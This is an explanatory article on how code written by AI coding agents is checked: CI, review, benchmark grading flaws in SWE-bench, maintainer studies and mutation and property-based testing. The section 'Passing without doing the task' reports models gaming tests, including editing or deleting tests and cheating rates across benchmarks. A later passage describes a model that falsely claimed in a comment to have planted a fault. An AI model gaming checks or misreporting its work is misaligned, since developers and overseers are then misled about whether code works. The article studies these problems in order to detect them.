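# Validating code written largely by AI systems, including the tools AI developers use themselves

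## What does validating AI-written code involve, and how much of it is there?

Validating AI-written code means finding out whether software that a language model wrote does what it should. Code counts as AI-written if a model produced the lines, regardless of who set the task or approved the result. Most of the methods are older than language models. Programmers have tested, read and monitored each other's code for decades, and a few have proved theirs correct mathematically. But at some companies, language models now write most new code. They increasingly do so as coding agents, which can read files, edit code, and run commands and tests over many steps without a person typing each one. Some of these companies develop the models themselves, so some of this code ends up in the tools that build and check later models.

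### From a request to running software

An invented example shows the points at which AI-written code is checked. A company runs a website where office workers book meeting rooms. People keep forgetting their bookings, so a product manager asks for an email reminder one hour before each meeting, and a developer passes the request to a coding agent.

The website's code is kept in a repository, which stores all the project's files and the history of every change to them. The agent searches the repository for the part that handles bookings, edits two or three files and runs the test suite, the collection of automatic tests that the code must pass. Each test is a short piece of code that feeds the program a known input and compares the result with the correct one. Programmers call the source of the correct result the oracle. The agent also writes a new test, which creates a booking for 09:00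 and checks that the reminder goes out at 08:00. Test runs at this stage catch crude faults, such as a misspelled name or a sum that adds an hour instead of subtracting one. The agent reads the error message, corrects the code and runs the tests again, often several times before anyone looks at the code.

Once the tests pass, the agent saves its edits as a commit (a recorded change to the repository) and opens a pull request (a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before the project accepts it). In *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, Kumari describes this whole process as what separates agents from earlier assistants, which suggested a line or completed a function and left the rest to the developer.

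The pull request sets off continuous integration, a system that builds the software and runs its tests on every proposed change. Repeating checks the agent has already done is useful, because the agent may have run only some of the tests, or the code may have worked only because of a setting on one machine. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* lists typical steps: a search for leftover "to-do" notes, linting (an automatic tidy-up of the code's layout), tests of the code itself, and integration tests, which run the change alongside the programs and services it has to work with. Many projects add a scan for security holes. For the reminder, an integration test might show that the mail service rejects the message. Or an old test might show that cancelling a booking now crashes the site, because the new code looks for a reminder to delete and bookings made before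 the change have none. A fault like this, in something that worked before, is called a regression. Continuous integration is very good at finding regressions in behaviour that the tests cover, but it doesn't help with the rest.

The next step is code review. A reviewer reads the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, then approves the change, rejects it or asks for corrections. Reviewers can find faults that no test checks for. For example, the site might also send reminders for cancelled meetings, a log file might now store everyone's email address, or the agent might have written a second copy of a function the project already had. Some companies also use an automated reviewer, a model that reads the change and reports suspected faults.

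One fault in the example could get past all of these checks. Suppose the offices are in London and the database stores times in UTC, the international reference time, which matches London time in winter and is an hour behind it in summer. The agent's code treats the stored time as local time. A 10:00 meeting in July is stored as 09:00, so the reminder goes out at 08:00, two hours before the meeting instead of one. The agent's test passes all year because it contains the same mistake. It inputs 09:00 and checks that the result is 08:00, without accounting for time zones. A reviewer who remembers how the database stores times might notice, but the diff doesn't show that part of the code because the agent didn't change it.

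After approval, the developer merges the pull request into the main version of the code. The next release puts it into production, the live system that customers use. Careful teams release in stages, starting with one office or one percent of users, and watch error rates before going further. This monitoring catches faults that depend on real load and real data. For example, the site might try to send eight thousand emails at once at nine every morning and be cut off by the mail provider. The team can then revert the change, which undoes the merge and restores the old behaviour, but it cannot recall emails already sent. The July fault is harder to spot, even in production, because it causes no crash and sets off no alarm. The team will probably learn of it when somebody complains.

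### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation, which this example has so far treated as one. Verification means checking that the code meets its specification, which is an informal or mathematical statement of what the software must do. The specification for the reminder is one sentence long, and code that sends the email two hours early violates it. Validation, in the narrow sense, means checking that the software is what its users need. Suppose the team fixes the July fault and every reminder now arrives exactly an hour ahead. The code would be correct, but it could still be nearly useless. People who forget meetings may be away from their desks and not read email, or the real problem may be rooms that stand empty because nobody cancels the bookings, in which case a reminder the day before would do more good.

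Nearly everything on the route above is verification. A test compares the program with an expectation that somebody wrote down, and a mathematical proof does this for all inputs at once. Narrow validation happens mostly at the start, when someone frames the request, and at the end, when users try the result. A reviewer who knows the users may do a little in between.

The distinction is blurry in practice because specifications are incomplete. The product manager did not mention cancelled bookings, so a reminder for a cancelled meeting could be either a breach of the specification or a gap in it. A human programmer might ask. An agent can ask too, but it can also fill the gap with a plausible guess, which then looks like any other line in the diff. Because the two questions are hard to separate in daily work, "validate" covers both from here on, and the narrower words appear only where the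 difference matters.

### When the author is an agent

Code follows the same route to production whoever writes it, and the most visible change agents bring is in the amount of code. Using yearly figures from GitHub, where a large share of the world's programmers keep their repositories, Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September alone, about six times as many as in March. These figures count pull requests, not lines of code, and GitHub treats the share as a minimum because it attributes a pull request to an agent only when it can detect one.

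The floor may be well below the true level. The shares and counts together imply roughly 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September. Excluding those identified as agents' work, the number still grew from about 90 million to under 165 million in six months. People may have written far more by hand, but undetected agents seem at least as likely an explanation.

Computers can do much of the extra checking, but this takes more computing power. GitHub added 4 million processor cores in 2026, and each upload of code can trigger thousands of additional reads by continuous integration and scanning systems, according to Kumari. Human reading time does not grow in the same way, and *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude developer Anthropic, already describes human code review as a bottleneck. Changes made by AI agents are not especially easy to read, either. According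 to Rojas, 87% of pull requests started by agents alter more than one file, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent.

People accept most pull requests begun by AI agents. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of the GitHub report, the share of these merged within two weeks rose from 83% in February to 90% in September, while the share for other pull requests stayed at about 86%. A merge records only that somebody accepted the change, so the higher rate doesn't show that agents write better code than people, though some may. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) covers a study of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, in 78.9% of which a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing. @IT also reports that new repositories have supplied about 55% of all commits on GitHub since June, and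 a project a few weeks old may well have no second person to review changes.

A programmer who writes the reminder by hand has to form some idea of how bookings work, even a wrong one, and a colleague can ask her about it later. When an agent writes it, there may be no person who ever forms that idea. This is not entirely new, since programmers have always pasted in code they only half understood, and large systems have long been too big for one person to understand fully. Still, some teams now treat it as normal. Anthropic has described how it reviews the code of Claude Code, its own coding agent, now that Claude writes roughly 90% of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that this description includes a claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight,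 too fast for a person to easily follow each round. If nobody understands the whole design, the checks have to catch mistakes that the author's own understanding used to catch, and faults like the July one, which depend on knowing a fact from a different file, become a particular concern.

Finally, the same model may write the code, write the tests and review the result. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge, and Claude wrote most of those changes. This review can still help, because a model that starts afresh with the instruction to look for bugs may well find some that it introduced earlier. The danger is correlated errors, which are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases. They make the second check less useful than its own accuracy suggests. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten faults in a random sample, but the one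 it misses is always of a kind that the author also misses. The reviewer will then do worst on the faults that survive the author's own tests. In the booking example, the model overlooked time zones both when writing the code and when writing the test, so the passing test was very weak evidence that the code worked.

### How much code AI systems write

The best-known figures come from Google and Anthropic. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). In *Cloud Next ’26*, Pichai (2026) put the share at 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% on 22 April 2026. He describes this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers" but does not explain how it was counted. The unit could be lines, characters or whole changes, and he does not say whether a line still counts after an engineer has rewritten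 half of it. "Approved" also leaves open how closely anyone read the code.

Anthropic has disclosed more. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because attribution has gaps and the unattributed lines include automatically generated files that no human typed. Its leaders have also put the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Counting lines gives a larger share to whoever writes longer code. Total output has also grown, with the typical Anthropic engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

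Google and Anthropic reported these figures themselves, and both sell the models in question. Pichai gave Google's figure in a post about a Google Cloud sales conference, in a passage on Google as the first customer for its own products. This is no reason to think the numbers are false, but no outsider has checked them. Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% also can't be meaningfully compared, because only one of the companies has said what it counts.

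Newer figures are scarce. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) was still citing the April figure on 21 October. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, which covers Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call, reports that some Google teams shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors after adopting a new model, but it gives no updated share of AI-generated code. Anthropic's latest figure is 90% for Claude Code, which is a single product, so the figure cannot extend the company-wide series.

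Other companies have reported figures that are even harder to compare. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* collects about a dozen, including 60% at Airbnb, over 65% of new code at Snap, and a rise from 29% to 84% in four months at the financial company Chime, which counts AI-assisted code. Microsoft's figure of 20 to 30% looks low beside these, but it refers to code in the company's repositories, not only new code. The two measures can differ widely. If a codebase of ten million human-written lines grows by one million in a year, and AI writes three quarters of the addition, the AI-written share is 75% of the new code but about 7% of all the code.

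Nobody has measured how much code AI writes across the industry. The closest substitute in EconoTimes is a survey of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do, conducted by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software. On average, respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That definition is broad enough to include a lot of code that a person mostly wrote.

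## What does it show when AI-written code passes the tests?

A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result on the inputs the test supplied. It is indirect evidence about other inputs, and its strength depends on how similar those inputs are to the tested ones and on how the code came to pass the test. The test missed the July fault in the reminder example because it repeated the author's mistake. More often, the test is correct but doesn't include the case that fails.

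*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database, so that the program receives the password in an environment variable (a named value that one program passes to another). Environment variables have to be text, so the human-written fix converts the password to text first. Coding agents produced 25 patches, or sets of edits, that skipped the conversion. All 25 passed the project's own test because it used the password "secret", which is already text, but they fail if someone's settings give the password as a number, such as 12345.

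How strongly a pass suggests that code is correct depends on how often wrong code also passes. Suppose that half of an agent's patches are correct, and that 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones pass the tests. A patch that passes is then about 83% likely to be correct. If 60% of the wrong ones pass, the likelihood drops to about 61%. An agent that can run the tests normally keeps correcting its code until everything passes, so any remaining faults are ones the tests can't detect. This usually improves the code, but it also raises the share of wrong code that passes, which makes a pass weaker evidence of correctness.

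### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence on this question comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) released in 2023. Its tasks are based on resolved issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch.

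OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark uses two sets of tests to grade a patch. The first set failed on the old code and must now pass, which is the evidence that the patch fixed the issue. The second set passed on the old code and must still pass, which guards against regressions. The model does not see any of these tests, and it fails the task if any test fails.

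In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and filter out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The 500 that remained, called SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability, and scores are now close to the maximum. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a model evaluation company's results page, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

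The tests come from the original pull requests. Programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, so they don't always separate correct solutions from wrong ones. To measure how many wrong patches pass, Yu and colleagues used language models to write extra tests for the Verified tasks, partly by generating wrong patches that passed the old tests and then writing tests to catch them. When they regraded 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

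Stronger tests can also be wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks where their new tests depended on details of the human fix, and they revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Some errors remained. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) includes a recheck of 90 Django patches. Of the 60 that the stronger tests had rejected, eight were correct, and of the 30 that they had passed, three were wrong. If Django is typical, the new tests correctly reject a little over one in six of the patches that pass the original tests, and they miss some other wrong patches. One in five is still a reasonable rough estimate of the total share that is wrong.

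### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, the people who decide what a project merges, look for more than correct behaviour in a change. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared SWE-bench grades with maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers took part: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the automatic grader, and either accepted each one or requested changes. The pull requests covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

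Review decisions are noisy because two competent maintainers can disagree about the same change. To estimate the noise, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. This adjustment treats the acceptance rate for merged human patches as a perfect score, and assumes that maintainers are about equally strict with human and AI patches.

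After this correction, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rates, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the five models' patches passed the grader and maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the correction. METR summarizes this as roughly half of test-passing patches being unfit to merge. All three projects showed a corrected gap, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

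The 68% baseline is the least certain part of this comparison. It rests on 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be 55% or 80%, and METR's published error margins don't include that uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some patches as already part of their project, which would inflate both the baseline and the gap. But even a baseline of 55% would leave a gap of about 16 points, so these problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

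Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality (such as verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions), damage to other parts of the code, or failure to fix the issue properly. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers judged that more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality as the only complaint. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

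The tests should have caught the patches that didn't fix the issue, but clumsy code may work perfectly and only cause the project problems later. Because objections to clumsy code could be nitpicking, METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of what the automatic grader gave them.

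METR does not claim that the agents could not produce mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises after reading the reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could probably resolve many of the quality complaints. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, because the patches applied to old versions of the code. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

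The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the exercise with models from 2026. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports co-author Joel Becker's argument that even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. The study itself offers weak evidence against this, since merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic grades. That difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when METR includes only the models that led the field at release.

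Newer benchmarks suggest that later models have the same problem. *SWE-Gate* (2026) includes separate tests for requirements, such as compatibility, that maintainers had raised in real code reviews. Many patches that passed the functional tests violated these requirements. Snorkel AI (2026), a vendor of AI training data, runs a benchmark with a "tasteful solve rate" that measures quality as well as correctness. In July its three leading models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each reached only 34.7%. Opus 5 scored 97% on Verified, but Snorkel's tasks are different, so the quality standard can't explain the whole gap. Neither benchmark is a substitute for asking maintainers to judge the code.

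### Correct code that fails

Yu and colleagues say that a correct patch must pass a project's tests, but that a wrong one might pass too. OpenAI's audits show that a correct patch can also fail them.

For its February 2026 audit of Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue does not mention, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that was not in the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover all three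 bugs that the original pull request fixed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI picked problems that a model kept failing, so 59.4% doesn't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. But it represents 82 tasks, so the rate across all 500 is at least 16%. METR had maintainers review patches that the grader had failed, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue in 27. But METR's check was small, and it counted a patch as wrongly rejected only if the patch satisfied a maintainer, which takes more than working code.

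The audit also makes a score of 97% look odd. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks, Opus 5 failed 15 and passed at least 67 that OpenAI's reviewers had found extremely difficult or impossible because of faults in the task. OpenAI's findings suggest that the explanation is contamination, where test material appears in a model's training data, although an able programmer might also guess some of the unstated details from the project's conventions. The issues and their fixes are public, and each frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix, or specific wording from the issue, for certain tasks. While working on a Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not explicitly ask for. A pass obtained this way is better evidence of the model's memory than of its ability to write code for an unfamiliar project.

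OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Coding agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered tasks that the filter did not flag, so the counts exclude any faults it missed.

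OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since tests that reject correct code make its models look worse than they are. But some of the faults in Pro make models look better than they are. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. The Verified audit was poorly suited to finding weak tests because it began with problems that o3 struggled to pass. Yu and colleagues began with patches that had passed, so they could not find correct ones that the original tests had rejected. A full account of a test suite needs both kinds of sample.

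A company's own test suite can also pass faulty code or fail sound code. Failing sound code does more harm when the author is an agent, because the agent may keep changing the code until it satisfies the bad test.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent may also make the tests pass without solving the problem, for example by altering the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. In the earlier calculation, it raises the share of wrong patches that pass, potentially to nearly all of them. Passing would then be almost no evidence that a patch is correct.

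*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests by cheating. It changes tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task, for example by requiring 3 when the correct answer is 2. Models were told to follow the description over the tests and to leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the altered versions of shorter programming problems.

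Newer models have long since replaced those. The rates also come only from tasks with no honest way to pass, so they probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The findings on what reduces cheating may be less out of date. On short problems with contradictory tests, a strict instruction to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Giving it the option of referring the task to a person then cut the rate to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the unaltered tasks, presumably because agents use test results to correct honest mistakes.

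More recent figures come from developers' system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. *Reward Hacking*, a third party's summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when instructed not to. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. The lower rates suggest progress, but a model that cheats on one impossible task in five after being told not to is still hard to trust with an unsupervised test suite.

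Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes a review in which an older Claude model summarised roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. Anthropic reports "some instances" of the model editing or deleting tests and checks in order to pass, but gives no rate. The behaviour evidently persists, but "some" could mean a dozen episodes or many thousands, and a model may act differently once it is in use.

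Several groups have compared models from different developers on coding and other tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in every frontier model tested, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful results, substantially increased it. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that a tracker from the security company Gray Swan, covering 25 scenarios, shows rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

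Opus 5.5 gets 11% on one measure and 4.1% on another, and neither number predicts what it would do in a particular company's repository. The choice of model clearly matters, though. Claude models are at or near the honest end of all three comparisons, and Grok models are at or near the opposite end.

Gaming can inflate published scores as well. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, compared results on SWE-bench variants under a standard and a stricter test set-up. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. Cursor attributes the drop to reward hacking, which it considers far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, though GPT models did not show the same increase. The stricter set-up may also have removed things that agents were using legitimately, which could explain some of the drop. But Cursor also reported a result that counts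 against its own product, which it had little reason to invent. The largest gap on SWE-bench Pro was for Composer 2.5, and Cursor concluded that the model's standard score mixed coding ability with access to known fixes.

Cheating by an agent is harder to detect in a large codebase than in a small program. When Zhong and colleagues had language models read the records of agents that had cheated, the models detected 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. A reviewer can see an altered test in the diff and ask why it changed, but code that games the tests without altering them is much easier to miss.

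## How can code be tested when an AI also writes the tests?

Whoever writes a test needs to know the correct answer. A model that has only the code tends to take the answer from it, so its test records what the program does, including its faults. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding an independent source of correct answers the oracle problem. It is older than language models, since earlier test generators also copied their expected results from the program's current behaviour.

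Suppose the room-booking website needs to count the days in a booking, including both the first day and the last. An agent writes this Python function:

```python
def days_booked(first, last):
    return last - first
```

A booking from the 3rd to the 5th covers three days, but the function returns 2, a classic off-by-one error. A model that reads the function and then writes a test for it may simply do the same subtraction:

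```python
def test_days_booked():
    assert days_booked(3, 5) == 2
```

The test passes and achieves full coverage, meaning that it runs every line of the function. But when somebody corrects the function, the test will fail, and a programmer or agent who trusts the test may put the fault back.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) gives an example of this reasoning. A model rejected a correct assertion (the line of a test that specifies the expected result) on the grounds that the function was "expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code.

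### How often generated tests lock in faults

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 merged pull requests from three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults in the code, such as a reversed comparison. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the faulty versions without access to the correct ones.

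Depending on the library, 8–17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault. The rest passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the generated test passed only if the function raised that error.

Even that low detection rate is higher than most test generators would achieve, because Charoosaei and colleagues counted failing tests. These tools usually keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given, so they discard tests that reveal a fault in that code.

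However, every version that the model tested contained a fault. If only one change in ten contained one, and the tests were otherwise similar, roughly 1–2% of the tests would lock in a fault. The faults were also artificial, and a stronger model might detect more of them, though the researchers suspect it might also follow the faulty code more closely. When they carried the faults and tests forward through later pull requests, 83–91% of the bad tests still accepted their faults at the end. The projects' own tests later caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but less than 8% in the other two libraries.

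AI-written tests can detect more faults when the model hasn't seen the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected wrong solutions that five models had written to short programming exercises. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation, after the faulty code, or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written from the description alone.

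Giving the model both the description and the code was hardly better than giving it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap. Coverage did not explain the difference, since nearly all the suites ran more than 90% of the lines. The difference probably came from the expected results, which were more likely to be correct in tests written from the description, even though those tests were often less likely to trigger the faulty behaviour.

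The 25% figure is not a general detection rate, because most of the models were small and the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. Real requests are also often vaguer than benchmark descriptions, but when Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with weakened descriptions, these still worked better than the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports a similar result, though from a very small sample of ten real bugs in a Java library. Models given only a written requirement produced expected results that agreed more with the requirement than with the program.

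### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite would detect a fault. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. It then runs the tests on each mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if every test passes. Each surviving mutant shows the programmer a specific change that the tests would not detect.

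Some mutants are equivalent, meaning that the change makes no difference to what the program does. For example, if a counter rises by one from zero, it makes no difference whether a loop stops when the counter equals 10 or when it is at least 10. No test can kill such a mutant, so the mutation score leaves it out:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

If the tests kill 76 of 100 mutants and 5 others are equivalent, the mutation score is 76/95, or 80%. The remaining 19 mutants reveal gaps in the tests that are worth looking at.

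Mutation testing needs a lot of computing power because the tests have to run on every mutant. No general procedure can identify all the mutants that behave the same as the original code, so someone may have to read the ones the tests don't catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) argues that this human time often matters more than the computing power. Its approach is to give a model the existing tests and ask for mutants that those tests would miss.

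A mutation score does not show that the expected results are correct. The bad test for "days_booked" kills the mutant that adds the two dates instead of subtracting them, but it also kills the mutant that adds 1 to the result, and that mutant is the correct function. A suite of such tests could score 100%. Mutation testing changes existing code, so it is also poorly suited to finding missing code, such as the time-zone conversion in the reminder example.

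Within those limits, language models are good at using the results. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of small Java programs after surviving mutants were fed back to the model. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for four Python modules, five times each. The same model was then given the surviving mutants and wrote more tests to kill them, for up to four further rounds. The added tests killed an average of 78% of the mutants that the first tests had missed (95% interval: 59% to 94%).

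Otterson also tried an OpenAI model in place of Claude for the further rounds, starting from the same first tests, and its kill rate was about 18 percentage points higher. This is only weak evidence that models from different companies have different blind spots, because one run accounts for much of the gap and some of it came from technical failures such as cut-off replies. An earlier analysis of the same question had produced an overwhelmingly significant result that was almost entirely due to cut-off replies.

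### Mutation testing at Meta

Meta has used this approach on a much larger scale. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH, which starts from a written concern, in this case privacy faults that engineers had found before. A language model plants a similar fault in a piece of code, producing a mutant. In response to a second prompt, it judges whether the mutant behaves the same as the original. If the behavior appears to differ, a third prompt has the model write tests that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. Ordinary software then runs the tests to confirm this.

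The system covered 10,795 classes from Meta's Android software. It produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, classed 4,660 of them as behaving differently from the original code, and generated 571 new tests. Almost half of the new tests (277) added no line coverage, but each of these caught a fault that the existing tests could not. A team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them.

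Engineers on WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, but judged only 36% of the tests they scored to be relevant to privacy. The acceptance rate was 56% at WhatsApp and 90% at Messenger. Foster and colleagues suggest that different team cultures may explain the gap. If so, the 73% reflects the reviewers as much as the tests.

The equivalence check initially found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. In many cases, the model that was supposed to plant a fault had only added a comment claiming it had, and the checking model wrongly classified the mutant as non-equivalent because of the comment. Removing added comments and discarding identical code raised the figure to 96%. The engineers had to read only the finished tests, not the mutants, which avoids much of the human effort.

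ACH's tests must pass on the current code, so they protect against future regressions but cannot find a fault that is already there. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system whose tests are instead meant to pass on the code before a change and fail on the code after it. A model infers the purpose of the change from its title, summary and code, and lists ways the work could go wrong. It then adds these faults to the old version to create mutants, and writes tests to catch them. Finally, the system runs the tests on the real change.

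A test may fail because the change has a bug or because the change worked as intended. This version of the method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% for ACH's tests, and most of these failures were false alarms. Filtering the failures with language models and hand-written rules cut human review by about 70%. Over about six weeks in 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about suspicious failures. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production.

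One real bug in five reports was a workable rate because engineers could dismiss a false alarm in minutes. They did not have to read the test. They received a short message describing the change in behaviour and were asked whether they expected it. Meta (2026) presents the approach as a response to the speed of agent-written code, since the tests need no regular maintenance.

These are Meta's own results, from changes it had already flagged as high-risk, and they don't show how many bugs the method missed. The method also checks only for regressions. If an agent misunderstands the request for a new feature, the old version contains no correct behaviour to compare the new code with.

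### Property-based testing

A property is a rule that the program should obey for every valid input. In property-based testing, the programmer writes the rule and a generator that produces random inputs, often hundreds. When the program breaks the rule for some input, the testing library usually reduces that input to the smallest example that still fails.

Splitting a booking in two should not change the total number of days. For dates "a", "b" and "c" in order, that gives:

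```python
days_booked(a, b) + days_booked(b + 1, c) == days_booked(a, c)
```

The faulty function breaks this rule every time, because the left side always comes out one day short. Nobody had to work out the correct number of days for any booking. However, a function that always returned 0 would pass, as would one that returned twice the right answer. Another rule, that a booking on a single day counts as one, would catch both. It is difficult to choose rules that together exclude most wrong programs, which is partly why programmers use this method less than ordinary tests.

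In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to write property-based tests. The agent read a module's code and documentation, looked for properties explicitly stated there, and wrote and ran tests for them using Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the fault was in the code or the test, then either report the bug or revise the test.

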